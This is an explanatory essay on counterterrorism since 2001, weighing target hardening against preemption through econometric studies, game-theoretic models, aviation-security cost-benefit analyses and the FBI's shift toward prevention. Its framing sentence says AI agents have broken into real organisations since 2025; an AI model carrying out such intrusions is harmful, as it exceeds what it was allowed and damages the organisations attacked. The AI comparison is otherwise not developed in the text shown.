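# Target Hardening and Preemption in Counterterrorism since 2001, and What They Suggest for Defence against AI Agents

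## The two strategies and what was known about them before 2001

Counterterrorism is government work to stop terrorist attacks and to limit the harm when attacks succeed. Most economists who study terrorism define it as the premeditated use or threat of violence by individuals or subnational groups who seek a political or social result by frightening an audience much wider than their victims. On 11 September 2001, nineteen members of al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's Islamist network, hijacked four American airliners and killed almost 3,000 people. In *Distribution of Transnational Terrorism Among Countries by Income Classes and Geography*, the economists Enders and Sandler (2005) put the losses at over $80 billion. No earlier terrorist attack had cost more than $2.9 billion or killed more than 500 people.

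After the attacks of September 2001, the United States and its allies made airliners, embassies, ports and public buildings harder to attack, and they also went after the people who might attack them. Governments had faced the question of how to divide their effort between these two strategies long before then. Since 2025, AI agents (AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a terminal) have broken into real organisations, and writers on AI now argue over the same question.

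*Target hardening* means making an attack on a particular place, person or system harder, costlier or less damaging, for example with metal detectors at airport gates or walls around embassies. Economists of terrorism use *preemption* to mean finding and stopping attackers before they act, through intelligence, arrest, sabotage or force. International lawyers use the word more narrowly, for a strike on an enemy whose attack is imminent. They distinguish it from *preventive war*, which a state begins against a threat it fears but that is not imminent. Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor in Iraq in 1981 was preventive in this sense, because no Iraqi attack was imminent.

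*Interdiction* is a form of preemption that stops a particular attacker or shipment on its way to the target. American customs officers did this in December 1999, when they searched Ahmed Ressam's car as he came off a ferry from Canada and found explosives he meant to use at Los Angeles airport. *Resilience* is the ability to keep working through an attack and to recover from it. It overlaps with hardening where a measure limits damage, as shatterproof glass does, but resilience helps only once an attack has got through.

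Each strategy has a drawback, and Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023) build their survey, *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, around the two. Hardening can cause *transference*, the shift of attacks from a protected target, place or method to a less protected one (criminologists call it displacement). Preemption can cause *backlash*, the new recruits, support or attacks that a government's use of force provokes. The economic reasoning behind both ideas starts from a group with limited money, people and weapons, which it uses where it expects them to achieve the most. Hardening means that one kind of attack takes more of these resources, so the group carries out fewer attacks of that kind and perhaps more of another. Preemption reduces the group's resources, while backlash replenishes them.

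### The United States on 10 September 2001

Before the attacks of September 2001, the United States practised some target hardening and some preemption, but little of either was aimed at suicide hijackings. Private contractors working for the airlines screened passengers under Federal Aviation Administration rules that allowed knives with blades shorter than four inches. Cockpit doors had not yet been hardened and could not withstand a determined break-in, and crews had learned to cooperate with hijackers because they expected them to want to land and negotiate. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the lead agency for terrorism inside the country, measured success by arrests and convictions, and reorganised around prevention only later. Abroad, the heaviest blow against al-Qaeda came on 20 August 1998, thirteen days after the group bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania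 and killed more than 200 people. The US Navy fired cruise missiles at al-Qaeda's training camps in Afghanistan and at a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that American officials linked to chemical weapons. Bin Laden survived, and the United States did not strike the camps again before September 2001.

The pattern of past attacks made weak defences at home look tolerable. Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, estimated that about 40 per cent of all transnational terrorist attacks (those that involve people or interests from more than one country) were aimed at the United States, but in recent years virtually all of the attacks aimed at it had taken place abroad.

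### What the early studies measured

Most of the evidence available in 2001 on the effects of either strategy came from one line of research, and its central work is *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993). Enders and Sandler took quarterly counts of transnational attacks from 1968 to 1988, split by type, and estimated how six government policies had affected each type. The counts in this line of research come mostly from ITERATE (International Terrorism: Attributes of Terrorist Events), a database that Edward Mickolus and colleagues compiled from the world's press and broadcasts. It records the date, place, deaths and injuries for each incident, and leaves out insurgencies, declared wars and purely domestic attacks.

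Their method joins two techniques. A vector autoregression is a set of equations, one for each type of attack, in which recent counts of every type help to predict the current count of each. Intervention analysis adds a variable that switches on when a policy begins. In standard notation

y(t) = A₀ + A₁y(t−1) + … + Aₖy(t−k) + Cx(t) + e(t),

where y(t) is the list of attack counts in quarter t, x(t) is 0 before the policy and 1 after it, and e(t) is what the equations fail to explain. The numbers in C are the estimated effects. If a policy has a negative number for skyjackings and a positive one for kidnappings, attackers have probably swapped one for the other. Studying skyjackings alone would miss the second half of that result, which is the main reason for estimating all the types together.

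The method cannot separate a policy's effect from the effects of other changes in the same quarter. In February 1973, a few weeks after American airports began to use metal detectors, the United States and Cuba agreed to prosecute or return hijackers. Cuba was the most common destination for hijackers from the United States, so the agreement may have caused some of the fall in hijackings that followed.

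Metal detectors, introduced in airports on 5 January 1973, are still the clearest case of hardening that achieved its immediate aim. Enders and Sandler found that they reduced skyjackings and attacks on diplomats, but that kidnappings, sieges with hostages and assassinations rose. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler's yearly plot shows skyjackings dropping steeply over the three years after 1973 while other hostage-takings climbed. Attackers had reason to switch, since a kidnapping can also bring ransom, the release of prisoners and weeks of news coverage. The switch was worse for victims in at least one respect, because kidnappings in the 1970s caused more casualties than skyjackings. Hijackers also adapted, and skyjackings picked up again between 1978 and 1981, after some attackers had turned to plastic guns and others to bottles of supposedly inflammable liquid, which they threatened to pour over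 themselves and light.

The United States fortified its embassies in October 1976 and again in October 1985. Attackers then laid siege to embassies less often and assassinated more people. Attacks on embassy grounds fell, and attacks on American diplomats outside the compounds rose.

The main evidence on preemption from this period is a single raid. On 5 April 1986 a bomb in the La Belle discotheque in West Berlin killed and injured American service personnel. The Reagan administration held the Libyan government responsible, and ten days later American aircraft, some flying from bases in Britain, bombed Libya and hit the compound of its ruler, Muammar Qaddafi. In the backlash, attacks on American and British interests rose sharply for about three months, then returned to their earlier average within about a year. Enders and Sandler found no noticeable long-run effect on attacks against American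 interests from the administration's whole "get tough" policy, which included two 1984 laws as well as the raid.

Enders, Sandler and Jon Cauley looked more closely at the aftermath of the 1986 US raid on Libya in *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism* (1990). After an initial surge in attacks, those that take substantial resources stayed lower for some time, while threats and hoaxes, which take almost none, became more common. That would fit groups that had brought forward attacks they were already planning and then had fewer resources left. The three economists still concluded that the raid did not curb terrorism. In 1994, Brophy-Baermann and Conybeare reported a similar pattern after six Israeli reprisals against Palestinian groups.

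The Libya raid is weaker evidence about preemption in general than its frequent citation suggests. The raid punished a state for an attack that had already happened, and it took few if any attackers out of action. Nobody has run a comparable test on quieter forms of preemption, such as arrests and the use of informers, which have no obvious start date to use in a statistical model.

The evidence as a whole is thin. Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, searched more than 20,000 publications on terrorism for the Campbell Collaboration, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of social policy. Only 354 gave any hint of evaluating a counterterrorism measure. After reading those they could find, the reviewers kept seven that met a moderate standard of rigour. Their pooled estimate for airport screening was about 6.3 fewer hijackings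 per period (95 per cent confidence interval 3.1 to 8.8) and 6.75 more attacks of other kinds (3.7 to 9.8).

Subtracting one figure from the other does not show that screening achieved nothing. The reviewers offered the pooling only as an illustration, because the studies counted in different units of time and many of their results overlap. The second figure also mixes incidents with counts of events that caused deaths or injuries, and an attack on a full airliner is not comparable to the kidnapping of one businessman. The seven studies are not independent of each other either. Enders and Sandler wrote or co-wrote three of them, and five rest mainly on Mickolus's chronologies.

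### How much of the threat moves elsewhere

The criminologists Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman rejected the economists' conclusions in 2006. *The Situational Prevention of Terrorism* (2016), a study of Israel's West Bank barrier that they co-wrote with Perry, Apel and colleagues, lists their objections. They argued that Enders and Sandler did not know the research on the limits of displacement, and that they overlooked the particular skills, knowledge and resources that each form of attack requires and the different purposes that attacks serve. They also doubted the economists' assumption that terrorist organisations across the world are closely connected, so that a group stopped in one place would reappear as another group elsewhere.

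Clarke and Newman come from situational crime prevention, a school that tries to reduce specific offences by making them riskier or more laborious, without trying to change offenders' motives. They agree with the economists that offenders weigh risk and effort against reward, but conclude that displacement is usually partial because the alternatives are also difficult. A hijacker who faces a metal detector could turn to kidnapping, but that needs a hiding place, guards for weeks and somebody able to negotiate, so he may settle for less. Evidence from ordinary crime supports this view. Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 studies and found no displacement in 68. In 39, they found a *diffusion of benefits*, in which offences also fell in unprotected places. Perry and his co-authors add that the hijackings that disappeared after 1973 did not return as bombings of airliners.

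Most of that evidence concerns ordinary offenders, and burglars may be a poor guide to a group that has trained for years to kill for a cause. Perry and his colleagues respond that total suicides in Britain fell substantially when the country replaced toxic domestic gas with less toxic gas, although people set on dying had plenty of other means. This is a good comparison for strongly motivated individuals, but a weaker one for organisations, which can assign the next task to someone else.

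Two later tests suggest that both camps were partly right. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, re-examined the effects of metal detectors with a different database and followed only groups that had attacked aviation before 1973. They found displacement to some methods, targets and weapons and diffusion of benefits to others. Enders and Sandler (2005) expected attacks to move from rich countries to poor ones after the security measures of 2001. They found this move only in attacks with American casualties, though attacks did shift towards the Middle East and Asia. They attributed the lack of a wider move partly to the fact that rich countries already had few attacks and poor countries many. They also noted that attackers who value a target highly enough may keep attacking it however well a government defends it.

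Even partial displacement changes how a government should spend on defence. The expected loss at a site is p × L × v(d), where p is the chance that attackers choose the site, L is the loss if they succeed, and v(d) is their chance of success, which falls as defence spending d rises. Strengthening the most exposed site makes the next one more attractive to attackers, so p changes with spending. A government that treated p as fixed would spend on the most exposed site until another dollar would save more elsewhere. *Games and Terrorism* (Sandler and Siqueira, 2008) gives an example, taken from the political scientist Robert Powell, in which the best plan spends less on that site. Some low-value sites should get nothing.

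### Why allies defend too much and attack too little

Transference becomes a political problem when the softer target is in another country. Sandler and Harvey Lapan showed in 1988 that two governments facing the same group can end up in a race to fortify, each hoping the group will attack the other instead. Sharing intelligence may make the race worse, because each government learns more precisely what to fortify.

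Arce and Sandler (2005), in *Counterterrorism*, extended the argument to the choice between the two strategies. Hardening mostly benefits the country that pays for it. Destroying a terrorist group benefits every country the group might have attacked, including those that did nothing, so each country has a reason to wait for another to act, which economists call *free riding*. They concluded that governments tend to supply too much defence and too little preemption, and that all of them end up worse off than if they had preferred preemption.

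A game between two countries, A and B, illustrates the reasoning with invented payoffs. Those for preemption are the ones Sandler and Arce used for the United States and the European Union, and those for hardening meet the conditions in Sandler and Siqueira's algebra. Each country may preempt, harden or do nothing. A country that preempts loses 6 and gives each country, including itself, 4. A country that hardens loses 4, gains 6 and shifts 4 of harm onto the other. Each cell lists A's payoff before B's.

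| | B preempts | B does nothing | B hardens |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A preempts** | 2, 2 | −2, 4 | −6, 6 |
| **A does nothing** | 4, −2 | 0, 0 | −4, 2 |
| **A hardens** | 6, −6 | 2, −4 | −2, −2 |

If B preempts, A gets 2 by preempting, 4 by doing nothing and 6 by hardening. If B does nothing, A gets −2, 0 and 2, and if B hardens, A gets −6, −4 and −2. Hardening is therefore A's best choice whatever B does, and by symmetry it is also B's. So both harden, and each ends at −2, because it gains 6 from hardening, spends 4 on it and suffers 4 of harm that the other country's hardening pushes across. Their combined result of −4 is the lowest in the table. If both preempted, each would get 2, since it would gain 4 from its own campaign and 4 from its ally's and spend 6. But neither country can do better by changing its policy alone, because while the other hardens, it would get −4 by doing nothing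 and −6 by preempting.

An exception relevant to what followed 2001 arises when terrorists aim most of their attacks at one country, which may then gain enough from preemption to act alone while its allies free-ride. Sandler and Arce raise the United States' benefit from its own campaign from 4 to 8, and it then preempts in a game without the option of hardening. If hardening is added back at the values above, the two strategies tie for the United States, each with a net gain of 2, so it prefers preemption if the benefit exceeds 8. Arce and Sandler note the irony that terrorists can solve the allies' coordination problem by concentrating their attacks on one of them.

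Other models qualify the claim about defence more than the claim about preemption. Sandler and Siqueira (2006), in *Global Terrorism*, found that a country hardens too much if its citizens and property are all at home. If its people are at risk everywhere, it hardens too little, because it ignores the safety that its measures give to foreigners on its soil. Preemption falls short in both cases. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2009), in *The Interplay Between Preemptive and Defensive Counterterrorism Measures*, objected that the two strategies do not really interact in Arce and Sandler's game. In their own version, countries first choose how much to preempt and then how much to harden. When the two countries are alike and attackers have no preference between them, each buys T/4c of defence, where T is the damage the group can still do after preemption and c is the effective cost of a unit of defence.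 Halving T therefore halves both countries' defences. The country likely to preempt is the one with expensive borders to guard and large interests abroad, which describes the United States fairly well.

Governments also have a domestic reason to overspend on visible defence, even when they have no allies. Voters can see guards and scanners but not informers. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita showed in a 2007 model that a government seeking re-election will therefore spend too much on measures the public can see, even though attackers can see them too and change their tactics.

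The payoffs in the table assume, most importantly, that preemption works and provokes nobody. They also assume that the two countries are equally threatened, cannot make a binding agreement and play only once, and they leave out the people who live where the preemption happens. The figures are invented, and small changes to them alter the comparison. If hardening pushed no harm abroad, two countries that both hardened would each end at plus 2, the same as if both had preempted. The case against hardening therefore depends on how much of the threat moves, which Clarke and Newman dispute. If each campaign of preemption succeeded only half the time, its expected benefit to each country would fall from 4 to 2, and two countries that both preempted would each end at minus 2, no better off than if both had hardened. They would also end at minus 2 if preemption always worked but each campaign provoked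 a backlash that reduced each country's payoff by 2.

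## Aviation security after 2001: cockpit doors, screening and air marshals

After the attacks of September 2001, the United States spent first on aviation security, where it used both strategies. Reinforced cockpit doors, checkpoint searches and armed guards on board are target hardening, because they work against any attacker, known or unknown. Watchlists are a form of interdiction, since they stop only people the government has already identified.

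### Doors, checkpoints, marshals and lists

Until 2001 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted cockpit doors to be easy to kick open in case the crew became trapped (Skores, *What an airline passenger encounters when they try to storm a cockpit*, 2026). After the attacks it gave airlines until April 2003 to fit doors that resist break-ins, small-arms fire and shrapnel, and told them to keep the doors locked. The order covered more than 6,000 aircraft, at $30,000 to $50,000 a door (Stewart and Mueller, *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures*, 2008). Nobody has stormed the cockpit of a commercial aircraft flying in the United States since 2001, though passengers still try. In May 2026 a man on a Frontier Airlines flight from Puerto Rico threw his shoulder against the door until people on board restrained him.

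In November 2001 Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which took over the checkpoints from the airlines' contractors. The Federal Air Marshal Service, whose armed officers travel in plain clothes, grew from 33 marshals to between 2,500 and 4,000 (the exact number is secret). From 2003 pilots could volunteer to carry guns in the cockpit.

The FAA's no-fly list held twelve names on 11 September 2001. The government has since built a central database of known and suspected terrorists, from which it draws a no-fly list and a longer list of "selectees", whom screeners search more thoroughly. Since about 2010 the TSA, rather than the airlines, has compared passengers' names with these lists.

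Other rules followed particular plots. Richard Reid tried to light explosives in his shoes on a flight from Paris to Miami in December 2001, and screeners afterwards began making passengers remove their shoes. Limits on liquids followed the London liquid-bomb plot of 2006, and full-body scanners spread quickly after a man hid a bomb in his underwear in 2009. The plotters in each case chose a hiding place that checkpoints were not searching at the time, an example of transference between methods. All three plots involved flights from airports outside the United States.

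### How the layers combine

The TSA describes its defences as some twenty "layers of security", most of which apply before boarding. No layer has to be good, because an attacker must get past all of them. If layer i stops an attacker with probability pᵢ, and the layers work independently, then

P(stopped) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Eleven layers that each stop only one attacker in ten would together stop 69 per cent.

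*Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks* (Stewart and Mueller, 2018) applies this formula to a terrorist organisation that sends a passenger with a bomb and is not deterred. Of every 100 such attempts, intelligence, police, lists and checkpoints stop about 69 before boarding, and passengers and crew stop about 9 of the remaining 31. About 8 of the remaining bombs are defective, and the aircraft survives half of the 14 explosions, so the organisation destroys about 7 aircraft. About 15 percentage points of the overall 93 per cent success rate are therefore due to defective bombs and strong airframes rather than to the government.

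The individual probabilities are judgements, because Stewart and Mueller had little data on how often each layer works. They chose phrases such as "probably not" and converted them into numbers (25 per cent, in that case). They found that changing one number has little effect on the total. If checkpoints stopped nobody, the layers together would still stop 90 per cent. But the organisation's chance of success would rise from about 7 per cent to 10, which is a large increase for the organisation.

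Passengers' willingness to fight back may be the most important change since 2001, and it costs nothing. The old habit of cooperating with hijackers ended on 11 September. Passengers on United Airlines Flight 93, the fourth aircraft seized that day, learned by telephone what had happened to the others and fought the hijackers, and the aircraft crashed before it reached its target. Passengers helped to overpower Reid three months later, and in May 2003 passengers and crew on an Australian domestic flight overpowered a man who had stabbed two flight attendants with wooden stakes. Passengers' help is less certain if trained hijackers rush the cockpit while its door is open. RTCA, an American aviation standards body, found in 2011 that such an attack could succeed within seconds, before passengers understood what was happening.

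The formula's weakest assumption is that the layers are independent. Crew members might hold back if they think a marshal is on board, and one intelligence mistake can disable several layers at once.

### The Christmas Day bomb and the checkpoint tests

The weaknesses in both lists and checkpoints showed on 25 December 2009. Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a young Nigerian equipped by al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, flew from Amsterdam to Detroit with explosive sewn into his underwear. Five weeks earlier his father had warned the American embassy in Nigeria that his son had come under the influence of extremists. Officials added the son's name to the intelligence agencies' largest database of suspects, but not to the smaller one that feeds the no-fly and selectee lists. He also kept his American visa, partly because an official misspelled his name when checking whether he had one.

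The metal detector at Amsterdam could not detect the explosive. The aircraft survived because the bomb burned instead of exploding, and passengers and crew seized Abdulmutallab and put out the fire. The visa system, the no-fly list and the extra searches had all failed for the same reason. A White House review concluded in January 2010 that the government had held enough information to have potentially disrupted the plot, but that its analysts had not put the pieces together. This was a failure of preemption more than of hardening, though much of the money spent afterwards went to scanners.

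The scanners did not make checkpoints reliable. In June 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The department removed the TSA's acting head the same day. ABC News put the failure rate in 2017 tests at around 80 per cent. Undercover testers know the procedures and do not fear prison, and their bombs do not have to work, so they probably get through more often than terrorists would. Even so, the 2015 detection rate of about 4 per cent is far below the 30 per cent that Stewart and Mueller later assumed for checkpoints. If checkpoints detect only 5 per cent, security in their model still stops 91 per cent of attempts, mostly because of layers that the TSA does not run.

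An Inspector General audit in March 2026 raised serious questions about the TSA's screening equipment, according to CBS News' *Is the TSA making airport security more convenient*. Brian Sullivan, a former FAA special agent, told CBS that the machines could not reliably identify explosives in shoes. The TSA had stopped making passengers take their shoes off in July 2025.

### The price of a life saved

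Whether any of this is worth the money depends partly on how often attackers would succeed without it. Stewart and Mueller's 2008 report considered only one danger, a repetition of the September attacks, and divided the yearly cost of a measure by the number of lives it could be expected to save:

cost per life saved = C / (R × D),

where C is the yearly cost, R is the share of the risk that the measure removes, and D is the number of deaths expected each year without the new security.

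Stewart and Mueller assumed that security measures before boarding remove half the risk. They divided the other half equally among doors, marshals, and passengers and crew, or 16.67 per cent each. Press estimates put marshals on about 5 per cent of flights, but Stewart and Mueller used 10 per cent because marshals may be sent to the riskier flights. This cuts the marshals' share of the risk reduction to 1.67 per cent. Stewart and Mueller set D at about 300 deaths a year, assuming that the 2001 attacks would be repeated once every ten years.

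Each year, hardened cockpit doors cost $40 million and save 50 lives (0.1667 × 300), or $800,000 per life. Air marshals cost $900 million a year, including the seats that airlines give up, and save 5 lives (0.0167 × 300), or $180 million per life. American regulators usually accept costs of $1 million to $10 million per life saved.

The figure of 300 is a guess, and its authors say that one possible estimate is close to zero, because hijackers had killed nobody inside the United States in the years before 2001. The results move in proportion to it:

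| Attacks on the scale of 11 September | Expected deaths a year | Doors, cost per life saved | Marshals, cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a year | 3,000 | $80,000 | $18 million |
| One in ten years | 300 | $800,000 | $180 million |
| One in a hundred years | 30 | $8 million | $1.8 billion |

Hardened cockpit doors cost less than $10 million per life saved unless attacks like those of September 11 would occur less than once in 125 years. Air marshals would meet that threshold only if there were almost two such attacks a year. Marshals cost 225 times as much per life saved as doors whatever attack rate is assumed, so this comparison is much more reliable than either cost estimate.

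The ratio depends on how the risk reduction is divided among the security measures. Stewart and Mueller therefore tried the best case for the marshals, in which no other measure works, and still got $30 million per life saved. They add that marshals on more than 30 per cent of flights would then be cost-effective, but this assumes a fixed budget. Tripling coverage would take roughly three times as many marshals, so the cost per life saved would stay about the same.

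### Break-even analysis

The 2008 method counts only deaths and requires an attack rate that nobody knows. *Break-even analysis* instead calculates how often attacks that would otherwise succeed would have to occur for a measure's benefits to equal its cost. If C is the measure's cost, L is the loss from one successful attack, and ΔR is the risk reduction the measure adds to that of existing measures, the break-even rate is C / (L × ΔR).

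Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, calculated how often otherwise successful attacks would have to occur for three measures against hijacking to pay for themselves, assuming a loss of $50 billion for one aircraft flown into a building. The first was a secondary barrier, a light gate that the crew locks across the aisle before opening the cockpit door. Fitting it to every American airliner would cost $13.5 million a year and cut the risk by 5 percentage points, so it would pay for itself if there were more than one such attack in 200 years. Armed pilots, at $22 million a year and 2 points, would need one in about 50 years. Air marshals, at $1.2 billion a year and 1 point, would need 2.4 attacks every year. Before rounding, the reduction from marshals is nearer 0.66 of a point, which raises their threshold to about 3.6 attacks a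 year.

They also priced a package that would put barriers on all aircraft, double the money for armed pilots and cut the marshals by three-quarters. It would lower the risk by 5.8 points. Keeping all the marshals would increase the reduction to 5.9 points but cost an extra $900 million a year.

Only the 2018 paper, on bombs, also rates police work. It assumes a 15 per cent chance each year of an attack that would succeed without any security, and a $25 billion loss from a successful attack. On these assumptions, the benefit per dollar is as follows.

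| Measure | Benefit per dollar spent against bombs |
|---|---|
| Joint terrorism task forces (FBI and police teams) and other police | $0.69 |
| Bomb-sniffing dogs | $0.44 |
| No-fly list and passenger pre-screening | $0.31 |
| Checkpoints and document checks | $0.15 |
| Intelligence | $0.12 |
| Behaviour-detection officers | $0.05 |
| Air marshals | $0.02 |

Stewart and Mueller accept any measure that returns more than 33 cents for each dollar spent, a margin for doubt that they take from British guidance on workplace safety. The task forces pass that test. They also fail the ordinary test of returning at least a dollar, and would break even only if there were a serious attack every four or five years. The only measures in the paper that return well over a dollar are resistance by passengers and crew, and PreCheck, which gives faster screening to travellers who have passed a background check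 and saves the TSA money.

The behaviour-detection officers watched passengers for signs of nerves or deceit. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed more than 400 studies and found that people who rely on such signs detect deception at a rate equal to or slightly better than chance. Air marshals had made 59 arrests by 2007, none related to terrorism. In 2005 they shot dead an unarmed and apparently disturbed passenger at a Florida airport.

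Neither hardening nor preemption is better value overall. Task forces and intelligence are both preemption, but one returns nearly six times as much as the other. Doors and checkpoints are both hardening, and the gap between their returns is similar. The measures with high returns are mostly cheap and present on every flight.

The ranking probably understates the value of police work because the model leaves out attackers who switch targets. It credits each measure with the whole $25 billion whenever a bomb plot against an airliner fails, but a bomber who sees the checkpoint and chooses a railway station instead still kills people. Stewart and Mueller themselves write that the sensible course for terrorists is to give up on airliners. An arrest usually stops the same man from choosing another target. Deterrence also weakens the case against air marshals. The model sets aside half of each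 measure's cost for deterrence, but nobody can observe the hijackers who stayed at home, and a government that is unusually afraid of a rare disaster could reasonably keep the marshals.

Farrow and von Winterfeldt (2020), in *Retrospective Benefit–Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies*, estimated large net benefits from research projects that improved airport patrols and the assignment of marshals to international flights. The projects produced software that randomises schedules so that attackers cannot predict them, while giving more cover to the flights that matter most. This finding is compatible with Stewart and Mueller's, because a cheap program that improves a billion-dollar service can be an excellent investment even if the service itself is a poor one.

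The two pairs of researchers still disagree about a basic assumption, however. Farrow and von Winterfeldt value an improvement in security without knowing the absolute level of risk. To do this they must assume rationality, which apparently means that the agency already buys security up to the point where it is worth its price. Stewart and Mueller deny that it does. Independence is also a concern. The Department of Homeland Security paid for *Centers of Excellence Landscape III* (von Winterfeldt, Rose and colleagues, 2022), a university centre's review of 25 such analyses of the department's own research projects, and Farrow was a co-author. Mueller had argued since 2006 that the United States exaggerates terrorism, and he also held a post at the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours smaller government.

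### Costs that the estimates leave out

The 31-cent return on the no-fly list counts only government spending as a cost and omits the harm to people listed by mistake. In January 2005 police handcuffed Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, at San Francisco airport because an FBI agent had ticked the wrong boxes on a form. She spent years in court before a federal judge ordered the government to correct its records in 2014. Others complained that they could not find out whether they were on the list, and in the same year a judge in Oregon ruled that the procedure for challenging a listing was unconstitutional. The government then began to tell American citizens and permanent residents who asked whether they were listed. In 2020 the Supreme Court allowed Muslim men to seek damages from FBI agents who they said had kept them on the list because they refused to become informers.

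After 2009 officials had a strong incentive to list more people, because leaving someone off could end their careers, while a mistaken entry usually only stopped someone else from making a journey. Leaked documents that *The Intercept* published in 2014 showed 47,000 people on the no-fly list, up from fewer than 4,000 before the attempted bombing on Christmas Day 2009. More than 40 per cent of the 680,000 people on the wider watchlist had no recognised link to any terrorist group. These figures do not measure how many entries were wrong.

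Reinforced cockpit doors have also led to deaths. On 24 March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, waited until the captain left the cockpit, locked him out and flew into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Crews can open such a door from outside with an emergency code in case the pilots collapse, but anyone inside can block the code. French investigators found that the door's security design had made it impossible to get back in before the crash. For a time, European regulators advised airlines to keep two people in the cockpit at all times, which American airlines already did.

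How much this counts against the door depends on the same guess about how often attacks happen. If 11 September is repeated once every ten years, American doors save 50 lives a year, and a crash like Lubitz's would have to happen every three years to cancel that benefit. If it is repeated once in a hundred years, the doors save 5 lives a year, and one such crash every thirty years would cancel that. No pilot has used a locked door in this way on an American airliner since 2001.

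### Secondary barriers in 2026

A cockpit door gives no protection while it is open, and on long flights pilots must open it for meals, rest and the lavatory. Flight attendants have usually blocked the aisle with a drinks trolley while it is open. Congress ordered a second barrier for new aircraft in 2018, and the FAA issued the rule in 2023, estimating the cost at $35,000 per aircraft. The barrier must delay an attacker for at least five seconds, long enough for the crew to shut and lock the door.

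The FAA delayed the barrier requirement by a year when airlines asked for more time, and it took effect on 25 August 2026, according to the magazine Airways. Some fleets are still short of equipment. JetBlue asked for an extension until July 2027 because Airbus had no certified barrier ready for the A220, according to AVweb's *JetBlue Seeks FAA Extension Over A220 Cockpit Barrier Delay*. Infobae's *La segunda barrera que nació del 11-S* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Southwest had barriers on about 45 aircraft and American on more than 30.

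The rule leaves out cargo aircraft and the thousands of passenger aircraft already in service. At the FAA's price, fitting 6,000 of them would have a one-time cost of about $210 million, less than a fifth of what Stewart and Mueller say the air marshals cost each year. The pilots' union is pressing for these aircraft to be fitted, and an FAA advisory committee made recommendations on the issue in September 2025, but the agency has not yet required it.

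## The FBI's move from solving cases to preventing attacks

Preemption aims to stop a hijacker long before he comes up against a locked cockpit door. In the summer of 2001, the FBI missed a chance to find two of the September 11 hijackers weeks before the attacks. The inquiries that followed helped persuade the government to rebuild the FBI around preemption.

### What the Bureau missed

The fullest account is in *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the independent 9/11 Commission's 2004 report. In January 2000 the CIA watched Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi travel to a meeting of al-Qaeda members in Malaysia. The CIA knew that Mihdhar had an American visa, and in March it learned that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles, but it put neither man on the State Department's watchlist.

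On 11 June 2001 analysts from the CIA and FBI met FBI agents in New York who were investigating al-Qaeda's bombing of the destroyer USS *Cole*. The CIA analyst knew about Mihdhar's visa and the flight but did not mention them. An FBI analyst held back intercepted messages about Mihdhar because they carried a warning not to share them with criminal investigators without the Justice Department's permission. Two days later Mihdhar got a new visa, and on 4 July he flew to New York.

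Another FBI analyst connected the information on 21 August. A week later, her colleague asked the New York office to find Mihdhar. The request was marked "Routine", which gave the office 30 days, and the attacks came 14 days after it was sent. The office assigned the search to an intelligence agent, and when a criminal investigator on the *Cole* case asked to join it, headquarters refused.

Agents called the barrier between these two kinds of investigator "the wall". Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, the government could wiretap suspected foreign agents without the evidence of crime that an ordinary warrant requires. To keep prosecutors from using the act to avoid that requirement, Justice Department rules limited what intelligence agents could pass to them. The Commission concluded that everyone involved in the Mihdhar search had misunderstood the rules, and that the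 criminal investigator could lawfully have taken part. Changing the law would therefore not have been enough to get analysts to talk to each other.

The Bureau also had little capacity to study threats that did not belong to a case. On 10 July 2001 Kenneth Williams, an agent in Phoenix, warned headquarters that bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. The staff of the congressional intelligence committees' Joint Inquiry reported that several of the people he addressed did not receive the memo before the attacks because of limits in the FBI's electronic system. The staff also said that a culture built on prosecutions gave agents little reason to do preventive analysis. Dale Watson, the FBI's head of counterterrorism, told the Commission that he wished he had had 500 analysts working on bin Laden instead of two.

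### New rules and more agents

In October 2001 Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which lowered the wall between intelligence and criminal investigations. The 1978 Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act had required gathering foreign intelligence to be "the purpose" of a wiretap, and the new law changed this to "a significant purpose". A special appeals court upheld the change in November 2002, and prosecutors and intelligence agents could then work on the same suspect together.

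Robert Mueller, who became the FBI's director a week before the September 11 attacks, made preventing terrorism the Bureau's first priority. In 2002 he moved 518 field agents out of criminal work, 400 of them from drug cases, and most went to counterterrorism. The Bureau also expanded its joint terrorism task forces from 35 in September 2001 to about 200 now, with some 4,000 members.

The Attorney General's guidelines have limited FBI investigations since 1976, when they were introduced after revelations that the Bureau had spied on civil-rights and anti-war groups. In May 2002 Attorney General John Ashcroft loosened them to let agents looking for terrorists attend any public event and search the internet without first having a lead. In 2008 Attorney General Michael Mukasey created the *assessment*, an inquiry that an agent may open for an authorised purpose, such as preventing terrorism,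 without any facts that point to a crime or a threat. During an assessment agents may follow people, interview them under a false pretext and send informants to report on them. They may not open one solely because of a person's religion, race or political speech, but the word "solely" leaves room for these to be among the reasons.

Agents opened 42,888 assessments in two years to check whether people or groups were terrorists or spies, according to FBI figures that the *New York Times* obtained in 2011. They found reason to investigate further in 1,986 of them, or about one in 22. The assessments may have done little harm to the other people and groups if an agent only searched a database, but a good deal if an informant befriended them. A closed assessment also does not prove that somebody is harmless. Agents closed one on Tamerlan Tsarnaev in 2011, two years before he bombed the Boston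 Marathon.

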